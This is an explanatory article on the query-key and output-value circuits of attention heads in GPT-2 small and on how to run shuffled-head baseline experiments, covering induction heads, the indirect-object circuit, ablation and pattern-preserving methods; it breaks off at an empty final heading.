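# Shuffled-head baselines for query-key and output-value circuits in GPT-2 small

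## What are the query-key and output-value circuits of a head in GPT-2 small?

Attention heads are the units with which a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, moves information from one word of a text to another. A head's query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier words it reads, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what it writes after reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute, often claim that several heads share a role. A shuffled-head baseline is a control experiment that tests such a claim. The experimenter swaps the QK or OV weights among those heads, or replaces them with weights from other heads, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

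### The model

Much of the published work on attention heads concerns GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four language models OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes in at most 1,024 at a time. Each of its 12 layers has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token position separately. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists 12 heads per layer, which makes 144 in all. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 4.11 is the last head of the fifth layer.

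For every token position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of two learned embeddings, one for the token and one for its position in the text. Each attention part and each MLP reads the vector after a rescaling step, layer normalisation, and adds its output to the vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

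Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs simply add up. Software usually joins the twelve heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix, but cutting that matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, gives the same answer. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the attention output at position $i$ is

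$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)_i=\sum_{h=1}^{12}\;\sum_{j\le i} a^{h}_{ij}\;x_j\,W^{h}_{OV},\qquad a^{h}_{i}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i\,W^{h}_{QK}\,X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, written as a row of 768 numbers, and $X_{\le i}$ stacks those rows up to position $i$. $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$, and the table of these shares is the head's attention pattern. To compute these shares, the head turns the current position into a "query" of 64 numbers, $x_iW_Q$, and every available position into a "key" of 64 numbers, $x_jW_K$. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The QK matrix, $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}$, combines the query and key maps. $W_V$ turns each position into a "value" of 64 numbers, and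 $W_O$ turns the weighted average of the values back into 768 numbers, so $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$.

Within one head, the QK matrix affects only where the head attends, and the OV matrix affects only what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified transformers they studied, which have no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Researchers still use this division on much larger models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They found that all the sensitivity to rhyme was in the QK circuit, while the OV circuit just copied the line break.

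GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, called a bias, to every query, key and value, as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes. The QK and OV matrices leave these biases out. Multiplying a query by a key with their biases included gives four terms. The two that contain the key bias are the same for every source position, so the softmax cancels them. The other two are the QK score and $b_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}$, which raises or lowers the score of a source position whatever the current token is. The value bias matters less because the attention weights sum to one, so it adds the same vector at every position. Anyone who moves QK weights from one head to another has to decide whether to move the query bias too.

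### Why each matrix has rank at most 64

$W_{OV}$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix. Everything the head moves has to pass through 64 numbers. Its output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and $W_{OV}$ maps a subspace of at least 704 input dimensions to zero. $W_{QK}$ has rank at most 64 for the same reason.

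A head in a later layer picks up what an earlier head wrote only if the directions it reads overlap with the directions the earlier head writes. Because the bottleneck limits each head to 64 of 768 dimensions, two heads can easily have little or no overlap.

$W_V$ and $W_O$ should also be studied as a product, because the individual factors are not unique. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse changes both factors but not the head's behavior. The 64 intermediate numbers therefore have meaning only within their own head, and pairing one head's $W_V$ with another's $W_O$ would generally give a meaningless result. So a swap of OV circuits has to move $W_V$ and $W_O$ together, and a swap of QK circuits has to move $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together.

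### The induction circuit

The standard example of heads working together across layers is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Given "A B ... A", the head attends from the later A to B, the token that followed A last time (prefix matching), and raises the logit of B (copying). In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 spreads its predictions over common continuations when given only the token "N", but predicts "athan" with much more confidence after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N".

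One head cannot do this alone. The position of B initially holds nothing about A, so a head searching for "the token after A" has nothing to match. The usual solution takes two heads in different layers, and all four of their circuits have work to do:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back. Its QK circuit works on position embeddings. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the query as B's position and the key as the position just before it.
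2. The previous-token head's OV circuit writes the identity of A into the residual stream at B, in effect a label reading "the token before me was A".
3. At the later A, the induction head's query carries the current token, A, and its key at B carries the label. They match, so the QK circuit puts most of the attention on B.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since one head's output feeds another head's key. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the part of the induction head's score that does the matching is

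$$x_{A}\;W^{\mathrm{ind}}_{QK}\,\bigl(W^{\mathrm{prev}}_{OV}\bigr)^{\top}x_{A}^{\top},$$

with the later A on the left and the earlier one on the right. The OV circuit of one head and the QK circuit of another sit side by side in a single product. Damage to either breaks the match.

The best-documented pair of heads in GPT-2 small is previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest average attention to the preceding token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the most attention to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reached the same pair through the weights. It split head 5.5's query and key weights into components and found two that mattered most on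 a sentence about John, one for names on the query side and one for "token followed a name" on the key side. Editing those two removed the induction pattern entirely.

The two-head account of induction is incomplete even in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, where it should fit best. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it in such a model by letting only the paths in the account carry real information, and 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss remained. Adding paths through first-layer heads at the positions already named in the account raised this to 49%.

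GPT-2 can also implement induction through the query. An earlier head attends from the later A to the earlier A and copies the earlier A's *position* embedding forward. The induction head's query then shifts that position by one, so the head attends to B. Olsson and colleagues call this mechanism "pointer arithmetic" and reported evidence of it in GPT-2. It requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but the small models they trained do not. A matrix can easily perform the shift because GPT-2 small's learned position vectors form a helix, so moving by one position is roughly a rotation.

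It is unclear how much GPT-2 small relies on this route. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect, but they studied only one kind of sentence.

### The indirect-object circuit

That kind of sentence comes from a task called indirect object identification, in which "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. In the table of these classes, "subject" means the repeated name (John).

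| Class | Heads | Where they attend (QK) | What they write (OV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From the token after the first "John" back to "John" | Information about that name |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | A pointer to the first, and a sign that the name is repeated |
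| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to the names, mostly "Mary" | The name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last token to the names | The opposite of that name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mixed | Mostly names, and they matter mainly when the name movers are gone |

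The circuit uses the induction heads in an unusual way, taking their output as a pointer rather than as a prediction of the next token. The class labels are also looser than they look. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) counts ten previous-token heads and six induction heads in GPT-2 small, but only two of those six, 5.5 and 6.9, are on the list of Wang and colleagues. A head may consistently attend to the previous token without contributing to the model's prediction on a sentence about Mary and John. This ambiguity affects any experiment that compares heads inside a class with heads outside it.

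### Ablation and patching

Researchers support claims about a head's role with interventions, changing one part of the model during a run and observing the output. Ablation replaces a component's output with something that should carry no useful information. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish several versions, including zero ablation, which uses a vector of zeros; mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs; and resample ablation, which uses its output on a single other input from such a set.

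Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later layers depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, so an ablated name mover's output still showed that a name was present but not which one.

Activation patching, the general form, means recording an activation on one input, the donor, and inserting it into the model's run on another. With a well-chosen donor, it can show what a component's output encodes. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with their outputs on altered sentences. When the donor had the wrong position for the subject, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model preferred the wrong name. When the donor had the right position but a random name, it fell only to 2.45, so the heads' signal is mostly about position. A shuffled-head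 test differs from all of these methods in that it replaces weights, so the altered head still computes on the real input.

Ablation results can be hard to interpret because removing an important head may reduce performance only slightly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Olsson and colleagues warn that ablation measures only the marginal effect of removing a head, and that heads with similar functions can mask one another's effects.

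A large drop can mislead in the other direction. Knocking out the first layer's MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, but every later layer uses that MLP's output, so the result may show little more than that the model needs its first layer. Swapped weights can cause similar general damage by giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

The remedy is to compare the claimed heads with other heads. Wang and colleagues did this when they tested the name movers' OV circuits in isolation. They passed a name through the OV matrix and the unembedding and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the average head. A drop after an intervention needs the same kind of baseline, and which heads to use for it is a substantial question. If a swap among the claimed heads lowers the logit difference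 from 3.56 to 2.5, that is good evidence about those heads when the same swap among other heads leaves it near 3.5. If swapping the other heads also lowers it to 2.5, the experiment shows only that GPT-2 small works worse with its weights in the wrong places.

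## How is a shuffled-head experiment run?

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) ran a swap of this kind, with a baseline, on GPT-2 small and nine larger language models. Their study, *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025.

Song and colleagues wanted to know how induction works in a model with many previous-token heads and many induction heads. In a two-layer model with one of each, training only has to fit one pair of matrices together. GPT-2 small has several of each, spread over several layers, and in principle training could match each pair separately. Song and colleagues proposed the "common bridge representation hypothesis", which holds that the relevant early heads all write into one low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and the relevant later heads all read from it. If so, the QK matrices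 of the induction heads should be more or less interchangeable, and so should the OV matrices of the previous-token heads.

The OV circuit of a previous-token head and the QK circuit of an induction head interact through K-composition, in which the induction head uses the previous-token head's output in computing its keys. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their own results, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found that in two-layer models this information passes through a subspace separate from the ordinary token embedding. Song and colleagues shuffled the matrices for these two circuits and left the previous-token heads' QK circuits and the induction heads' OV circuits unchanged.

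### Choosing the heads

The experiment starts with two lists of heads. To draw them up, Song and colleagues ran each model on 100 prompts, each a block of 25 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and followed by a copy of itself, so 50 tokens in all. Each head $h$ gets two scores, both averaged over the prompts:

$$\text{prev}(h)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{t=2}^{50}a^{h}_{t,\,t-1},\qquad \text{ind}(h)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=26}^{50}a^{h}_{t,\,t-24}.$$

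The first measure is the head's average attention to the preceding token. The second is its average attention from position $t$ to position $t-24$, taken only over the repeated block. The token at $t$ first appeared at $t-25$, so $t-24$ holds the token that followed it, which is where an induction head should attend. The tokens are random so that grammar and meaning can't guide the head's attention.

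Song and colleagues ranked all the heads on each score and then screened the top ones by how well their weights fit together. The screening took pairs of one induction head and one previous-token head, discarded any pair below a cutoff on a "diagonal score" computed from the weights alone, and kept at most ten heads of each type from the pairs that survived. The text of the paper puts the average at 9 previous-token heads and 7 induction heads per model. The table of selected heads has it the other way round, with 7.0 previous-token heads and 8.9 induction heads. For GPT-2 small it lists the maximum of ten each:

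| Layer | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | |
| 3 | 3.3 | |
| 4 | 4.11 | |
| 5 | 5.2, 5.6 | 5.0, 5.1, 5.5, 5.8 |
| 6 | 6.0, 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 7.2, 7.10, 7.11 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The list includes the familiar pair, 4.11 and 5.5. It omits head 2.2, presumably because its weights failed the screen, although Wang and colleagues ranked it with 4.11 at the top for attention to the preceding token. It also omits head 5.9, which they class as an induction head. Some of the listed previous-token heads are in surprisingly late layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so 9.3 cannot feed any of the ten induction heads listed, and 8.7 can feed only 9.6. Replacing the OV matrix of 9.3 therefore cannot disrupt the handover from previous-token heads to induction heads that the experiment tests.

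### The swaps and their results

Song and colleagues compared three versions of each model:

- The original model.
- "Shuffle within", in which they randomly permuted the QK matrices among the listed induction heads. Every induction head kept its own OV matrix but attended according to a QK matrix from somewhere on the list.
- "Shuffle outside", in which they replaced each listed head's QK matrix with one from a random head not on the list.

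They then did the same with the OV matrices of the previous-token heads. Each head still attended one token back, but it used another head's OV matrix to write its output.

Shuffling QK matrices among the induction heads keeps every induction QK matrix in use somewhere in the model, while replacing them with QK matrices from other heads removes them all.

To measure the effect, they built 50 sequences, each a new block of $L$ random tokens repeated three times. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the third copy, starting with the sixth. A model that did not copy would have almost no chance of predicting these tokens, since every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Song and colleagues do not explain why they skip the first five tokens here. In their experiment on small trained models, where random filler surrounded the repeated blocks, they skipped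 the opening tokens because the model needs a few tokens before it starts to copy.

In GPT-2 small, shuffling matrices within the list changed the probabilities of the correct tokens only mildly, while replacing them with matrices from outside the list reduced those probabilities a lot. This held for both QK and OV matrices, and Song and colleagues concluded that the matrices within each list are approximately exchangeable. Shuffling also had a smaller effect than replacement in the larger models, and on three other tasks: copying lower-case words in upper case, indirect object identification, and labelling objects by category from examples in the prompt. A companion experiment, which restricted the QK matrices to an estimate of the shared subspace or removed that subspace, gave consistent results.

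It is hard to say how big these effects are. Song and colleagues show the GPT-2 result as a histogram of token probabilities and print no average for any of the three versions, so "mildly" cannot be turned into a number. They also leave out several things that a replication needs:

- the block length $L$ in the test
- how many random permutations and how many sets of outside heads they drew
- whether a head could keep its own matrix in a shuffle within
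- whether the outside matrices came from the same layers as the ones they replaced
- what they did with biases and layer normalisation

Their released code is the obvious place to look for the answers. The number of permutations they drew matters most, because a single lucky or unlucky one could account for much of a "mild" change. In another experiment in the same paper, where they deleted 50 induction heads from each model, they did repeat the random-head baseline with five seeds and show its spread.

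The cross-model evidence for the OV half of the experiment is also weaker because two of the larger models have short lists of previous-token heads. Falcon-7B's list has only one head, so permuting the OV matrices within it leaves the model unchanged, and the measured damage is zero whether or not the hypothesis is true. Mistral-7B's list has two, so half of all random permutations change nothing.

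### Why moving a whole head changes nothing

Swapping two complete heads in the same layer, with both their QK and OV weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Every head in the layer reads the same residual stream, and the attention output is a sum over heads. If slot $h$ holds head $\pi(h)$, where $\pi$ is any permutation of the twelve heads, the sum has the same terms in a different order. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe this as one of a transformer's "symmetries", changes to the weights that don't change the function. They need it because two separately trained models may have similar heads in different slots, and averaging the models' weights works badly until the heads line up. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, also shuffles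 whole heads as a "lossless" edit.

So the number of a head within its layer is only a label. A swap inside a layer can tell the experimenter something only if it splits heads up, giving one head's QK circuit to another head's OV circuit. Take two heads $a$ and $b$ in one layer and exchange their QK weights, leaving the OV weights where they are. Before the swap the two heads contribute

$$\sum_{j\le i}\left(a^{a}_{ij}\,x_jW^{a}_{OV}+a^{b}_{ij}\,x_jW^{b}_{OV}\right),$$

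and afterwards the attention weights trade places. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in the layer's output:

$$\Delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}\bigl(a^{b}_{ij}-a^{a}_{ij}\bigr)\,x_j\,\bigl(W^{a}_{OV}-W^{b}_{OV}\bigr).$$

The effect of a within-layer swap is the product of two differences, one between the heads' attention patterns and one between their OV circuits, so the swap does nothing if the heads attend to the same places or write the same thing. A swap that barely hurts the model could therefore mean that the heads have similar attention patterns or that they write similar things, and the experimenter has to look at the attention patterns to tell which.

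Exchanging the OV weights of $a$ and $b$ instead gives the same $\Delta_i$. More generally, permuting the QK weights of a layer by $\pi$ has the same effect as permuting its OV weights by the inverse of $\pi$, because both edits produce the same pairings. Shuffling either set of weights within a layer therefore only changes which QK weights are paired with which OV weights.

### When a swap crosses layers

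The induction heads on the GPT-2 list sit in five different layers. If each head receives the QK matrix of a randomly chosen other head on the list, then on average eight of the ten matrices move to a different layer. For the previous-token heads, the average is about 9.6 in ten. Most of the matrices therefore come from a different layer than the head that receives them, and the result above no longer holds in those cases.

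When head $h$ in layer $\ell$ receives the QK weights of a head from another layer, the change in layer $\ell$'s output is

$$\Delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}\bigl(\tilde a_{ij}-a^{h}_{ij}\bigr)\,x_j\,W^{h}_{OV},$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the attention weights that the imported matrix produces from the residual stream at layer $\ell$. They are not the weights the donor head had in its old place, because the stream there was different. Within a layer, swapping QK weights amounts to swapping attention patterns. Across layers it does not, and someone who copied a recorded pattern from layer 7 into layer 5 would be doing a different experiment, one in which layer 5 gets to use the result of computations that have not happened yet.

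The formula also shows that a QK swap is a fairly mild edit. The head still outputs a weighted average of its own value vectors, so it writes to the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions. An OV swap is more disruptive because the head slot then writes in directions that later layers may never have received from it.

An imported QK matrix can work only if the residual stream at its new layer already contains the information it reads. An induction QK matrix matches the current token against a label at each earlier position that records the preceding token. Head 4.11 writes these labels in layer 4, and all the listed induction heads are in layers 5 to 9, so a shuffle within the list never moves an induction QK matrix to a layer before the labels are written. QK matrices from outside the list, if they come from anywhere in the model, may depend on information that the stream at their new layer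 does not yet contain.

Layer normalisation causes a subtler problem. Each layer first centres and rescales the residual stream, then multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Every layer has its own gains $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$, and they sit in front of the query, key and value weights. Call the vector after centring and rescaling $n$. A head in layer $m$ computes its query as

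$$q=(n\odot\gamma_m+\beta_m)\,W_Q+b_Q,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $b_Q$ is the query bias. If the experimenter moves $W_Q$ and $b_Q$ as they are into layer $\ell$, the same weights now receive $n\odot\gamma_\ell+\beta_\ell$, and the head computes a different function of $n$. To preserve the original function, they have to correct the weights:

$$W_Q'=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_m/\gamma_\ell)\,W_Q,\qquad b_Q'=b_Q+\beta_mW_Q-\beta_\ell W_Q'.$$

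The same correction applies to the keys and values. It relies on an identity that Li and Shen use to absorb each layer's gain and offset into the weights that follow. Loading GPT-2 with the gains and offsets already absorbed, as some interpretability software does, applies the correction automatically.

The corrected swap seems the better default. If performance falls after a raw swap, the cause could be that the two circuits aren't interchangeable or that the two layers' gains differ. A replication could run both swaps and report the difference.

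### How many permutations there are

A random permutation leaves some heads with their own matrices. Each of $n$ heads keeps its own with probability $1/n$, so on average exactly one does, whatever the length of the list. With 7 heads there are $7!=5{,}040$ permutations, and the number that move every head is

$$7!\left(1-1+\tfrac{1}{2!}-\tfrac{1}{3!}+\tfrac{1}{4!}-\tfrac{1}{5!}+\tfrac{1}{6!}-\tfrac{1}{7!}\right)=1{,}854,$$

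or about 37%. With the ten heads of the GPT-2 list it is 1,334,961 out of 3,628,800, again about 37%.

This affects the comparison between the two arms. A shuffle outside replaces every matrix on the list. An unrestricted shuffle within replaces, on average, nine out of ten for GPT-2 and six out of seven for a list of seven, so it does somewhat less damage even if the heads are not interchangeable. Experimenters can fix this by drawing permutations at random and discarding any that leave a head in place, which takes about 2.7 tries per accepted permutation. For a list of seven, GPT-2 small needs so little compute that an experimenter can run all 1,854 permutations that move every head.

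### The procedure for GPT-2 small

The steps below follow Song and colleagues where they describe what they did, and fill in the rest with the choices argued for above.

1. **Score the heads.** Run the model on 100 prompts of 25 random tokens repeated once and compute both scores for all 144 heads. Fix the two lists before running any swap. Using the heads in the table above makes the result comparable with the published one.

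2. **Build the test set.** Generate 50 new sequences, each a random block repeated three times. A block of 25 tokens gives 20 usable positions in the third copy, so 1,000 probabilities for each version of the model. Record the original model's probability for the correct token at each position, and its logarithm too, since probabilities near 0 or 1 hide differences.

3. **Find each head's weights.** In Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, each layer stores all its query, key and value weights in one matrix of 768 rows and 2,304 columns. The first 768 columns are the queries, the next 768 the keys and the last 768 the values, and each group falls into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one per head. The 2,304 biases follow the same order. The output weights are a separate 768-by-768 matrix, in which each head owns 64 rows.

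4. **Check the code with a shuffle that should do nothing.** Permute the whole heads of one layer, moving all four sets of weights and the biases, and confirm that the logits match the original up to rounding error. The commonest mistake is to forget the output matrix. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026), which uses the same symmetry, makes the requirement explicit: the output projection has to undo the permutation of the queries, keys and values. If it stays as it was, each head's values go out through another head's output weights.

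5. **Shuffle QK within the induction heads.** Draw a permutation that moves every head. For each head on the list, copy in the donor's $W_Q$, $W_K$ and query bias. The query bias has to travel with the weights, because it too has meaning only within the donor head. The key bias, which the softmax cancels, can move or stay. Apply the layer-normalisation correction whenever donor and recipient sit in different layers. Always copy from a saved set of the original weights. Code that overwrites heads one after another will end up using some matrices twice and losing others.

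6. **Shuffle QK from outside.** Replace the same ten QK circuits with those of ten different heads drawn from the 134 that are not on the list, with the same biases and the same correction. The donor heads keep their own weights as well.

7. **Shuffle OV among the previous-token heads.** Repeat steps 5 and 6 with $W_V$, $W_O$ and the value bias, which have to move as a unit for the same reason. The correction applies to $W_V$ and the value bias only, since the output weights write directly into the residual stream and no gain or offset follows them. The layer's output bias belongs to the layer as a whole and stays put.

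8. **Restore the weights and repeat.** Reload the original weights after every draw, so that edits do not pile up, and run each arm many times with new random permutations and new outside heads. Save the average probability for each draw separately. Pooling all the token probabilities into one histogram mixes the variation between tokens with the variation between draws, and only the second shows how much the result depends on which heads the random number generator happened to pick.

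## How can an effect be split between where a head looks and what it writes?

Running the procedure for both circuits gives two drops in performance, one from replacing QK weights and one from replacing OV weights. These drops alone don't show how much of the behaviour comes from where the heads look and how much from what they write, because the damage from making both replacements rarely equals the sum of the damage from each. The experimenter also needs to score the model with both replacements in place.

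### The two-by-two design

The design compares four versions of the model, one for each combination of original and replaced circuits. Suppose the score is the average probability of the correct token on repeated random sequences. Here are some invented scores:

| | OV intact | OV replaced |
|---|---|---|
| QK intact | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| QK replaced | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Replacing QK alone costs 0.60 and replacing OV alone costs 0.50. Together that makes 1.10, which is more than the model had to lose. Replacing both costs only 0.65. The difference, 0.45, is the interaction. Write $F(q,v)$ for the score, with $q=1$ for the original QK weights and $0$ for replaced ones, and $v$ likewise for OV. Then

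$$I=F(1,1)-F(0,1)-F(1,0)+F(0,0)=0.80-0.20-0.30+0.15=0.45.$$

The credit each circuit gets depends on the order of replacement. If the experimenter replaces QK first, QK accounts for 0.60 of the 0.65 drop and OV for the remaining 0.05. If OV goes first, it accounts for 0.50 and QK for 0.15. Averaging over the two orders credits QK with 0.375 and OV with 0.275. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players.

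QK's share of the drop is 92% if it goes first, 23% if it goes last, and 58% as the average of the two. All three figures come from the same four scores. The average is a reasonable convention, but it adds no information to the other two figures, and reporting only the 58% hides how far apart they are.

The reason lies in how a head works. Its output is a sum of attention weights multiplied by what the OV circuit makes of each token. Let $\tilde a$ be the attention weights after the QK replacement and $\tilde W_{OV}$ the replacement OV matrix. With both in place, one head's output changes by

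$$\sum_{j\le i}\Bigl[(\tilde a_{ij}-a_{ij})\,x_jW_{OV}+a_{ij}\,x_j(\tilde W_{OV}-W_{OV})+(\tilde a_{ij}-a_{ij})\,x_j(\tilde W_{OV}-W_{OV})\Bigr].$$

The first term is the effect of replacing QK alone, and the second is the effect of replacing OV alone. The third appears only when both are replaced, so it belongs to neither circuit. If a head attends to the wrong token, its ability to copy the right one hardly matters. Asking what share of the head's effect is due to QK is then like asking what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Later layers add more interactions because MLPs and softmax are nonlinear. When the interaction is small, QK's share is nearly the same whichever circuit is replaced first, so "the share due to QK" is meaningful.

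The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In the example, switching from probabilities to log probabilities lowers the interaction from 69% to 41% of the total drop and raises QK's average share from 58% to 62%. If the model with both replacements had scored 0.075 instead of 0.15, the interaction would have been 0.375 in probabilities and zero in log probabilities, because replacing QK would have divided the score by four whether or not OV was also replaced. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

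In a shuffled-head test, the cell that replaces both circuits needs independent permutations for the QK and OV weights. If the same permutation shuffles both within a layer, whole heads move and the score goes back to 0.80. With outside heads, taking both circuits from one donor makes a second copy of that donor, while taking them from two donors makes a mismatched head, so these are different controls. Reusing the QK draw from the QK-only cell also helps prevent noise from the choice of donors from being mistaken for an interaction.

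Song and colleagues replaced the QK matrices of induction heads in one test and the OV matrices of previous-token heads in another, so the two circuits are in different heads. The same grid applies, but their results lack the fourth cell, where both sets of matrices are replaced. The two effects likely interact here too, because an induction head loses little when its label-matching QK matrix is replaced if the previous-token heads no longer write usable labels.

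Groups of heads can overlap in this way too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports separately removing five strong induction heads, the rest of the larger group they belong to, and the whole group from each of several models. Removing the five heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain on repeated random blocks. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of removing them and removing the rest added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group.

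### A two-by-two experiment on in-context learning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this design on activations in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who traced the indirect-object circuit.) They studied prompts that teach a task through a few examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. At the last token, a small set of heads collects information from the examples, and the sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

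One study examined why examples work better when each one can draw on the examples before it. It ran each model normally and again with attention between examples cut off. It then built function vectors from all four combinations, taking the queries and keys from either run and the values from either run, and scored each combination by the best accuracy reached by injecting its vector. Better queries and keys were the most consistent source of improvement, especially on prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples at a ratio of two to one. The contribution of the values varied more from case to case.

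In ambiguous prompts, letting information pass between examples concentrated the heads' attention on the unambiguous ones. Normalised entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.08 to 0.15 on average. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts, this preference disappeared and attention again depended mostly on position.

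Their experiment changed only the inputs to each head's QK and OV matrices, whereas a weight shuffle replaces the matrices themselves. The result therefore concerns what the earlier layers supply to the heads, and it leaves open whether another head's matrices could do the same job.

### Freezing attention patterns while removing a head

A head can affect later layers by changing what later heads copy or by changing where they look. Ordinary ablation mixes the two. Olsson and colleagues separated them with what they call a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs:

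1. Run the model normally, save every attention pattern and discard the predictions.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the pattern saved from the first run.

Removing the head can now change the values that later heads copy, but not where those heads attend. Comparing this with an ordinary ablation shows how much of the head's effect comes from changing their attention. A weight shuffle cannot separate these routes, because the altered head's output reaches the queries, keys and values of every later layer.

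In a model without MLPs, the frozen run is linear, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, so the ablation subtracts every term containing the removed head from the logits. This doesn't hold in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can disrupt an MLP just by shifting its usual input, even if the head had no meaningful role. They ran these ablations only on small models. In the ones without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because it hurt ordinary prediction and left more for the context to contribute.

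Pattern-preserving ablation can miss an important contribution to induction. According to the two-head account, previous-token head 4.11 contributes by supplying the keys that head 5.5 matches. Freezing 5.5's attention pattern preserves the result of that match, so ablating 4.11 should not disrupt this contribution, however important the head is.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used a similar method to test a claim about induction heads. As a language model trains, its word probabilities get better at predicting how long people take to read each word, until the fit stops improving or gets worse. This turning point roughly coincides with the appearance of induction heads and of heads that track grammar. Aoyama and Wilcox set the attention weights of one head at a time to zero, kept the original attention of all the others, and checked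 whether the fit to reading times improved most when the head was a specialised one. They did this for one- and two-layer GPT-2-style models and three Pythia models, at five points in training and on four sets of reading data.

In the smallest Pythia model, the effect of removing a head correlated at 0.7 with its induction score, which looked convincing. But they computed 200 such correlations, and none stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. The sign of the induction correlation also tended to flip between the GPT-2-style and the Pythia models. They concluded that the decline can't be attributed to specific heads. That seems fair for effects through copied content, but because the attention patterns were frozen, the experiment couldn't measure effects through changing where later heads attend.

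### Patching only the pattern or only the values

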